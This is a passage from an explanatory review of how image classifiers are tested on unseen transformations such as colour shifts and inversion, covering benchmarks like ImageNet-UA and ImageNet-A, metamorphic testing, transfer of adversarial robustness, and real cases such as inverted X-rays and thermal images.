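The first try changes only the hue, and it fooled the ordinary VGG16 on just over 14% of the pictures. If each try had a 14% chance of fooling it on any picture, only about 5% of the pictures would survive 20 tries (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). About 5% actually survived 1,000 tries, so the classifier must be much harder to fool on some pictures than on others. Later tries also allow larger changes in saturation, so the rise from 14% to the final result comes from stronger alterations as well as more attempts.

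In a second version of the search, the program looked for transformations that made the classifier choose a particular wrong class, and it succeeded 35.4% of the time. Each picture had nine possible wrong classes, and on average the program could make the classifier choose about three of them.

Hardening against small pixel changes gave almost no protection, and it had not helped with rotated images in the laboratory comparisons either. Training on colour shifts helped far more, but the network still lost about 20 points, so training on random shifts did not prepare it for every shift. The training also drew its shifts from the same ranges as the search, so the transformation was no longer unseen. Hosseini and Poovendran doubted that this network had learned anything deeper about the objects, and expected other kinds of alteration to fool it.

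Sample pictures were the only evidence offered that people could still name the objects, and the *SCOOTER* ratings did not settle the matter. The lack of better evidence matters more for a search than for a fixed transformation. If one shift in a hundred hides the object, a random sample will contain few such pictures, but a search may return many because a classifier is likely to get them wrong. Testers therefore need to show people the pictures the search kept.

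In *ColorFool*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) object that shifting a whole picture's colours often makes it look unnatural. Their search divides the picture into regions. It leaves people's colours alone, keeps the colours of sky, water and plants within plausible ranges, and recolours everything else freely. It also uses a colour system with a separate channel for perceived lightness, which HSV lacks.

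This suits an attacker who wants to escape notice. It is less useful for testing unseen transformations, because the classifier's training images probably included plants and skies in plausible colours.

### Testing without a list of right answers

Software engineers have a general method for tests like these. Someone checking a program that computes sines may not know the sine of 0.7, but does know that sin(x) = sin(π − x), so two different outputs would expose a bug. Engineers call this metamorphic testing. For a classifier, the rule is

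F(t(x)) = F(x)

for every transformation t that should leave the label unchanged. Nobody has to label the images, so a program can check millions of them. However, a classifier that answers "teapot" to everything would pass, so testers also need an ordinary accuracy score.

Two systems brought this style of testing to neural networks. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) adds effects such as rain, fog and blur to pictures from a car's camera, and checks that the steering angle stays close to its original value. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compares several networks built for the same task and looks for changes, such as different lighting, that make their outputs differ. Strictly speaking, this is differential testing, because it uses the other networks' outputs in place of a known right answer, and it misses any mistake that all the networks share. Both systems also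 favour inputs that activate parts of the network that earlier tests did not, much as software testers try to run every line of a program.

A metamorphic rule holds only up to a point, since nobody can see the road in thick enough fog. Hu and colleagues criticise earlier metamorphic tests for considering every possible setting of a transformation, instead of only the range that people tolerate. Their own requirements set the limit by experiment. They measure the change in a picture as

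Δ = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is a computed estimate of image quality relative to the original.

Hu and colleagues showed participants each picture for a fifth of a second and asked whether it contained a car. Five people judged each picture, nobody saw two versions of the same one, and the main experiment collected 80,000 answers. They then sorted the pictures by Δ and looked for the point where people became significantly less accurate than on the originals. This limit was 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.48 for colour jitter, which varies the colours at random. For frost it was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs and 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so a limit applies only to pictures like those in the experiment.

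None of the 13 classifiers they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. That sounds damning, but the rule for passing is extremely strict. With visual noise, ResNet-50's accuracy at telling cars from other things fell by only 0.45 points, from about 99.5%. To pass, a classifier must satisfy

drop + 1.645 × standard deviation of the drop ≤ 0

The standard deviation was 0.61 points, so even a classifier with no drop would have failed. To pass, it would have needed to score about one point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which was impossible because its accuracy on clean pictures was already 99.5%. A more useful test would check whether the drop stays within a small limit, such as two points.

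Hu and colleagues draw the strength of each change at random from within the human limit, so their scores are averages. A search for changes that break a classifier could use the same limit. But the limit reflects how well people do on a whole group of pictures, so some pictures within it may be unrecognisable, and people would still have to check what the search found.

### Whether hardening against one change helps with others

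The hardened network's failure on colour shifts is an example of a wider problem. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of alteration, then tested each network on all five. They used six or seven strengths of each kind, for a total of 32 attacks.

Three of the five, L∞, L1 and L2, add changes to the pixel values. L∞ limits the largest change to any single value, L1 limits the total size of the changes, and L2 limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Of the other two, one warps the image elastically and the other alters its compressed JPEG form.

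These alterations have far too many adjustable numbers for random tries to work well, so the attacks mostly use gradients, which show which way to change each number to push the classifier towards a wrong answer. The program changes the numbers slightly, recalculates the gradients and repeats.

Training against strong elastic warping made networks better at handling it but worse at handling all the other changes. Compared with training against L∞ changes, training against L2 changes gave slightly lower accuracy on L∞ attacks and higher accuracy on everything else. Because L∞ was the usual choice for both training and testing, many published scores were probably too favourable.

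The study also shows that a test needs a range of strengths. If one attack is weak and the other strong, robustness can seem to carry over between them when it does not, or seem not to when it does. Kang and colleagues recommend a range that starts at a strength that barely affects a network trained on that attack, and ends where even such a network does badly or the images confuse people.

In *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Gulshad and Smeulders (2021) make strengths comparable in another way, by adjusting each alteration until it lowers an ordinary classifier's accuracy by about 10 points. On CIFAR-10, the average squared change in pixel values at that strength was about 12 for noise and 603 for a wave-like distortion, so the size of the pixel change is a poor measure of difficulty. They report that training on one natural alteration, such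 as occlusion, also helped with others. This result is more encouraging than those of the 2018 noise experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, perhaps because Gulshad and Smeulders used fairly mild alterations.

Their method is convenient for comparing classifiers but unsuitable for deciding what counts as recognisable. If two alterations each lower a classifier's accuracy by 10 points, one could still be trivial for people and the other nearly impossible. The scale that Xu and colleagues built from people's accuracy is better for deciding what is recognisable.

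### ImageNet-UA

Later in 2019, much the same team turned these findings into a benchmark. ImageNet-UA, which Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tests a classifier on six attacks that its developers should not have used in training. These are L1 changes, elastic warping, JPEG changes, fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. The search adjusts details such as the brightness of individual snowflakes. For each attack A, the score is

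UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the classifier's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the reference accuracies at those strengths)

The reference at each strength is the best accuracy that any network reached by training on that attack. A score of 100 therefore means that a classifier is as accurate against an unseen attack as the best networks trained on it. The overall score is the average over the six attacks.

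An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 14.0. Training against L∞ changes of moderate strength raised the score to 42.3, but at four times that strength it fell to 37.5. Over the same range, the network's score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, so a developer who tested only against L∞ would have missed that the network was getting worse at handling the six other attacks. The best result from training against a single kind of change was 50.7, with L2, and training against both L2 and L∞ changes added only 0.2.

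More training data helped less here than in the laboratory comparisons with people. A larger network scored 13.4 with standard training and 19.0 after training on about a billion images. This is a worst-case test, so a network trained on many images of ordinary snow may still misclassify an image whose snowflakes were placed to cause an error.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) later expanded the benchmark in a revision that keeps the paper's title and original date but includes models from as late as 2023. The expanded benchmark has 19 attacks, eight of which count towards the score. The score is now simply the average accuracy under those eight attacks. They also tested some networks on the same eight alterations, first with random settings and then with settings found by search.

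| ResNet-50 version | Random settings | Searched settings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix augmentation | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment augmentation | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Hardened against L∞ changes | 40.6% | 10.0% |
| Hardened against L2 changes | 43.2% | 13.9% |

The two hardened networks are the worst with random settings and the best with searched ones, so measuring the worst case instead of the average can reverse a ranking. The hardened networks do badly with random settings mainly because hardening lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. The L2 version classified 56.1% of those correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Both of these networks lost about a quarter of their original accuracy under random alterations.

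The majority vote of four raters, who were given a choice of labels, was right for 95.4% of the clean pictures and 91.2% of the altered ones. Human accuracy was lowest, at 80.2%, for an effect called Glitch, which greys the picture and shifts its colour channels sideways in bars. The best classifier, DINOv2, scored 27.7% on the attacks.

This comparison shows that classifiers fail on pictures that people can recognise. It does not show how well people would do on snow patterns chosen to fool people, because these patterns were chosen only for their effect on classifiers.

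A worst-case score also depends on how good the search is, so a high score may mean only that the search missed the classifier's weak points. In one comparison, a classifier kept 74.1% accuracy against 1,000 randomised tries per picture but only 7.2% against the gradient search. Random tries worked for Hosseini and Poovendran because they had only two numbers to vary. Against small L∞ changes, DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy under a standard gradient search and 0.0% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of searches.

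### What "unforeseen" can guarantee

In ImageNet-UA, an unforeseen attack is one that developers did not use in training. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, define the term more narrowly. They call a test unforeseen if it allows every altered picture allowed in training, plus others. The worst-case error on the test therefore cannot be smaller than in training, and the question is how much larger it can be.

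Their answer depends on the classifier's features, the numbers that its earlier layers pass to the final one. For each picture, they take the two allowed versions whose features are furthest apart, and average that distance over all pictures:

V = mean over x of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖

Here h gives the features, and x₁ and x₂ are allowed versions of x. The extra error on the test is at most V multiplied by two constants, which limit how sharply the final layer and the measure of error can respond to a change in features. If the features do not change, V is 0 and there is no extra error. Le and Kayal's edge units come close to this case when the only allowed versions are a picture and its negative.

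Developers cannot calculate V for alterations they do not know about. Dai and colleagues assume that if the features vary little under the known alterations, they will also vary little under the unknown ones, and add a penalty during training to keep the variation small. On 100 classes of ImageNet-UA, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 26.2% to 29.5% in networks already hardened in a related way, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 75.0% to 69.4%. The assumption therefore seems to hold to some extent, but the gain is small compared with the loss on ordinary pictures, and the assumption is not guaranteed to hold for a transformation as different as colour inversion.

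### Keeping the test out of training

The most important rule for all these tests is to keep the test transformations out of training. Kang and colleagues ask developers not to train on their six attacks, but encourage them to train on others. The larger version of ImageNet-UA has 11 extra attacks, partly for tuning, so developers can adjust their methods without using the eight used for scoring. Breaking the rule can change results greatly, as the two VGG16 networks show. They scored 5.7% and 69.1% in the same colour search, and the only stated difference between them was training on colour shifts.

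A published test can become less informative even if every developer obeys the rule, because developers try many training recipes and keep the ones that score well. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 70% on a new transformation, and tests them all on the same 500 pictures. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 74% on average, although it is no better than the rest. Over several years, selection by many developers also favours recipes that resemble the test. These recipes do improve accuracy on the test, but the gains may not extend to anything else. Mintun and colleagues found this pattern in augmentation recipes, which did worse on distortions unlike the usual ones.

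Published test pictures can also end up in later collections of web images. Searching for transformations gives some protection because it makes new pictures for each classifier, so memorising the old ones doesn't help. But a developer can still train on the same family of transformations, as with the colour shifts.

Testers can slow this down by keeping some transformations private and limiting how often each developer may submit a classifier. Eventually they need new transformations. If classifiers score much lower on the new ones than on the old, even though people find both equally easy, that would suggest the old test no longer measures how well classifiers handle unseen transformations.

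### A worked test

Suppose a tester invents a new recolouring rule and applies it to 500 photographs. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Originals | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 92% | 70% | 22 points |
| People | 97% | 95% | 2 points |

The excess drop is 22 − 2 = 20 points. Subtracting people's drop allows for pictures that the rule made harder for everyone. The 95% interval on the classifier's 70% is

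±1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ ±0.04

or about 4 points either way. The interval for the excess drop also depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose the classifier lost 120 pictures and gained 10, while people, with one answer for each version, lost 15 and gained 5. The interval is then about ±4.4 points, so the excess drop is clearly above zero. This covers only the choice of photographs. Retraining the classifier with another random seed, or recruiting different people, could change the result further.

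Percentage points can mislead when the starting accuracies differ, so the tester should also compare how many times each error rate grew. The classifier's error rate nearly quadrupled, from 8% to 30%, while people's less than doubled, from 3% to 5%. The classifier's error rate therefore rose more than people's on both measures.

The totals also give a minimum number of clear failures. The classifier got 150 altered pictures wrong. It had got at most 40 of these wrong before the change, and people failed to recognise at most 25 of them after it. So at least 85 are pictures that the classifier got wrong only after the change and that people could still recognise. The tester can look through these for a common cause, such as the classifier relying on one colour to identify a class.

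Now suppose the tester searches over 100 settings of the rule for each picture, and the classifier's accuracy falls to 40%. The human score of 95% no longer applies, because people judged pictures made with the fixed setting. The tester shows people the 300 pictures that the classifier got wrong, and they recognise 240. The other 60 should not count as failures, and the tester should continue searching on them for settings that leave the object recognisable.

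A reader needs four facts to interpret any such score: how recognisable the pictures were, what evidence there is that the transformation was unseen, how strong it was, and whether the tester fixed or searched for the settings. For the first version of this test, the report might contain:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognisability | People scored 97% on originals and 95% on altered pictures, with three seconds per picture and no one seeing both versions |
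| Evidence that it is unseen | The tester invented the rule after the classifier's release; the closest operation in the published training recipe is a hue shift |
| Strength | One setting, which cost people 2 points |
| Fixed or searched | Fixed before the classifier saw any pictures, with one altered version of each |

If a test searches for transformations that break the classifier, the last row should also give the range of settings searched, the number of tries per picture, and whether the search used gradients. Otherwise a later tester who gets a lower score cannot tell whether their classifier is worse or their search was better.

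## Whether test scores predict errors in use

Cars don't encounter colour-inverted streets, so someone choosing a classifier for a car could reasonably object that its score on colour-inverted images is irrelevant, and that the tester should have photographed streets in the rain instead.

The usual reply is that testers can photograph known problems, such as rain, but not problems nobody has thought of, so strange transformations like the distortions in LAION-C stand in for those. This reply assumes that classifiers that cope better with artificial changes also cope better with natural ones. To support that assumption, researchers need to score many classifiers on both kinds of image and account for their accuracy on unaltered images, because a better classifier tends to do better on everything. The evidence would be stronger if adjusting a classifier's training to improve its results on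 artificial changes also improved its results on natural ones.

Spratling suggests that a classifier should ideally recognise the objects it knows however far an image is from the training data. Failing on a recognisable negative is then a fault in itself, whether or not it predicts errors in use. This is a fair definition of the ideal, but someone choosing between two imperfect classifiers still wants to know which will make fewer mistakes on the road.

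### A comparison of 204 classifiers

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers on artificial and natural changes. The artificial changes included noise, blur, simulated weather and tiny adversarial perturbations. The natural tests used unaltered images from datasets such as ImageNetV2, a new test set collected to replicate ImageNet's, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

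To allow for ordinary accuracy, they fitted a curve β to 78 classifiers with standard training. The curve predicts a classifier's accuracy on the natural test from its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The effective robustness of a classifier f is how far it beats that prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is its accuracy on ordinary photographs and acc₂ its accuracy on the natural test. Suppose standard classifiers that score 80% on ordinary photographs average 65% on the natural test, and those that score 90% average 76%. A classifier with 80% and 75% then has an effective robustness of 10 points, while one with 90% and 76% has none, although it is more accurate on both.

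The table shows the correlation between robustness to artificial changes and effective robustness on four natural tests. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| Natural test | Correlation with distortions | Correlation with adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
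| Video frames (YTBB-Robust) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between classifiers, and one of 0.61 for about 37%. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones weakly at best.

The ImageNetV2 result is less damaging than it looks, because there was little variation to predict. Ordinary accuracy predicted the standard classifiers' scores almost perfectly, and among the more accurate classifiers the best scored only 2.1 points above its prediction. There was more variation to predict on ObjectNet, but the correlation there was zero. The distortions included greyscale and saturation changes but not inversion, so the study is evidence about the general claim, not about negatives in particular.

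Training for the test might not help even if the correlation were high. Scores on brightness changes and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors for the natural datasets, but classifiers trained on these two distortions gained little effective robustness on those datasets. A buyer might still use such a score to choose between existing classifiers if their developers had not trained them on the distortion.

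### Where the gains carried over

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) changed how a ResNet-50 was trained and measured the effect on new collections of real images. One of these, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, toys and other renditions. Their augmentation method, DeepAugment, makes distorted copies of the training images by altering the internal values of an image-processing network and passing each image through it.

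| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |

Together, the two augmentations cut the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points without improving accuracy on ordinary photographs, so better recognition in general can't explain the gain. They also raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 19 points. Adversarial training narrowed the gap between the two columns from 56.0 points to 43.5, but only by making the classifier much worse on ordinary photographs. Because a gap can narrow this way, Taori and colleagues also check whether a change in training raises accuracy on the natural images.

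Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too. But augmentation made little difference when photographs came from a new country. A classifier trained on shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada got 27.2% wrong there and 56.7% wrong in France. With various augmentations, its error in France was between 55.4% and 59.3%. On photographs of clothing, no method did much to offset changes of size, viewpoint or zoom.

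The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues found in an appendix that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Artificial changes seem to be a reasonable guide to natural changes in similar properties, such as texture and sharpness, but a poor guide to changes in the objects themselves. If so, a test with negatives would be more relevant to strange lighting than to different-looking objects, such as French shopfronts. This explanation is uncertain because the pictures in ImageNet-R also differ from photographs in shape and perspective, as *CNS-Bench* (2025) points out.

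Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison using weather in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They trained models on images of ordinary streets to assign a class to every pixel, then compared the models' scores under artificial distortions with their scores in real snow, fog, rain and darkness.

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
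|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 distortions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

These correlations do not adjust for ordinary accuracy, so they are not comparable with those of Taori and colleagues. Some of the agreement must come from good models doing well everywhere. Artificial snow looks unlike real snow to a person but was the best predictor, and artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. So an unrealistic appearance is not enough reason to dismiss a test. The poor result for night is not surprising, because the standard brightness distortion makes pictures lighter.

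### Models trained on web images

These comparisons are harder to repeat with models trained on web-scale datasets, because their training images may already include the natural change being tested. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on about a billion Instagram pictures cut one large network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram has many drawings and paintings, and they acknowledged that without examining the training images they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a real shift for that network.

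More recent evidence is mixed. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that large pretrained models, including CLIP, do well on datasets in which researchers control how the test images differ from the training images, but often less well on real-world data. Pretraining raised a ResNet-50's average score from 60.1% to 82.6% on the controlled datasets and from 52.6% to 67.8% on the real-world ones, a gain about a third smaller.

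Two papers describe methods that helped CLIP-type models handle both natural and artificial image changes. *CLIP-RD* (2026) trains a small model to imitate a larger one. It beat an earlier method by 1.1 to 2.0 points on natural variants of ImageNet and made fewer errors on ImageNet-C. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) adapts CLIP to the test images as they arrive. It beat its strongest rival by 0.7 to 1.7 points on four natural sets and also did well on artificial distortions. Both results fit the idea that robustness carries over from one kind of change to the other, but they would also be expected if the methods simply made the models better at recognition in general.

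A better test of the reply would score perhaps 50 web-trained models on ordinary photographs, on negatives and other recognisable transformations, and on natural changes such as night. Researchers could then check whether models that do better on negatives than their scores on ordinary photographs predict also do better than predicted at night. They would need to test each adjustable transformation at several strengths, since *CNS-Bench* found that the ranking of models can change as contrast falls. Nobody seems to have done this with negatives.

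### Where inverted images really occur

Hospitals store X-rays in a format called DICOM, and each file carries a tag that specifies how to display its grey values. The lowest value is black if the tag is MONOCHROME2 and white if it is MONOCHROME1. A program that ignores the tag and assumes one of these settings will give the classifier a negative whenever a file uses the other. Radiologists also sometimes invert X-rays on purpose. Ledda, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *The diagnostic value of grey-scale inversion technique in chest radiography*, studied whether this helps readers find eight kinds of chest abnormality, using images of 507 patients.

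Researchers at the University of Maryland tested how inversion and six other changes to hand X-rays affected a program that estimates a child's age from them. The program is a convolutional network that won a 2017 competition organised by RSNA, a radiology society (RSNA, 2024). According to *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the changes also included rotation and different contrast, and all except an added marker significantly increased the program's errors. Turning the hand upside down raised the average error from 6.9 months to 45.2.

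AuntMinnie gives no such figure for inversion. Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests* reports clinically significant errors on 57% of altered images from one dataset, but that figure combines all the alterations. So inversion did worsen a real medical system's performance, but it is unclear by how much. The program also estimates an age instead of choosing a class.

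Developers can prevent the problem with a simple check. In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, researchers made sure that bones were white in every file before testing a chest X-ray classifier. The lung cancer detector in *Deep learning-based algorithm for lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* combines one network for normal X-rays with another for inverted ones.

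The harm a weakness does also depends on how often the change occurs in use, which a test score doesn't measure. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of uninverted X-rays wrong and 50% of inverted ones, and 1 in 10,000 arrives inverted. The inverted images add only 45 errors per million X-rays. But if a software update made the program misread the tag from one machine and invert all its images, half the results from that machine would be wrong until somebody noticed.

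Thermal cameras can usually show warm things as either white or black, so switching modes inverts the picture. *Unsupervised Image-generation Enhanced Adaptation for Object Detection in Thermal images* (2020) describes a related problem in training a detector on artificial thermal images made from ordinary photographs. People in the artificial images had the opposite brightness from people in real ones, so the paper added inverted copies. This is a reason to expect errors when a user switches modes, but measurements of how much accuracy a classifier loses are hard to find.

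Dark mode is only a partial inversion because it usually swaps light and dark in text and backgrounds but leaves photographs alone. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, mention it as something every user encounters, but they tested other changes. They asked three models to find a given button or field in 390 screenshots of web pages. New visual styles with shuffled buttons lowered average accuracy by less than 3 points, while zooming out to 70% lowered it by 3 to 8 points.

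Restyling changed between 9% and 22% of individual answers from right to wrong or the reverse, but the average loss was small because the two mostly cancelled out. *OpenApps* (2025), which presents six apps for testing software agents, also found that an agent's reliability can vary drastically between versions of the same app. These versions differ in content as well as appearance, so that finding doesn't isolate the effect of dark mode either. All these models find or operate things on a screen, which is a different task from classifying a picture. The effect of dark mode on classifiers seems to be unmeasured.

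### Collecting hard photographs instead

Testers who distrust artificial changes can instead collect real photographs that classifiers get wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A this way, with 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes. They downloaded pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and deleted every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly or gave more than a 15% chance of belonging to the right class. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and picked clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter and 80 were in the final set.

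DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with at least 90% for ordinary classifiers on normal photographs of the same classes. The graduate students who built the set scored an estimated 90% on it. The pictures are therefore recognisable and, unlike negatives, realistic.

The pictures were chosen because a similar network failed on them, so the 2% doesn't show how often a classifier would err in use. This selection also affects comparisons between classifiers. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate ones, each extra percentage point on ordinary photographs came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. They take this as a sign that images filtered this way are hard for the classifier used as the filter, but not necessarily harder in general.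 After allowing for this effect, they saw no correlation between robustness to artificial changes and robustness on ImageNet-A.

The photographs also differ from ordinary ones in many ways at once. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidates and suggested several causes of failure. Some classifiers seemed to mistake a feeder for a hummingbird or to associate snow with shovels, and others mistook digital clocks for keyboards. These are plausible guesses, but as with other natural shifts, testers cannot use the score to separate one cause from another. Testers also cannot be sure that the photographs are new to a recent model, because they came from public websites.

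The two methods work better together. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues suspected from their dragonfly pictures that classifiers rely too heavily on colour and texture. A tester could check this for colour by changing only the colours in dragonfly photographs that a classifier gets right. If the classifier then gets many of them wrong and people do not, the suspicion about colour was correct, at least for that classifier.
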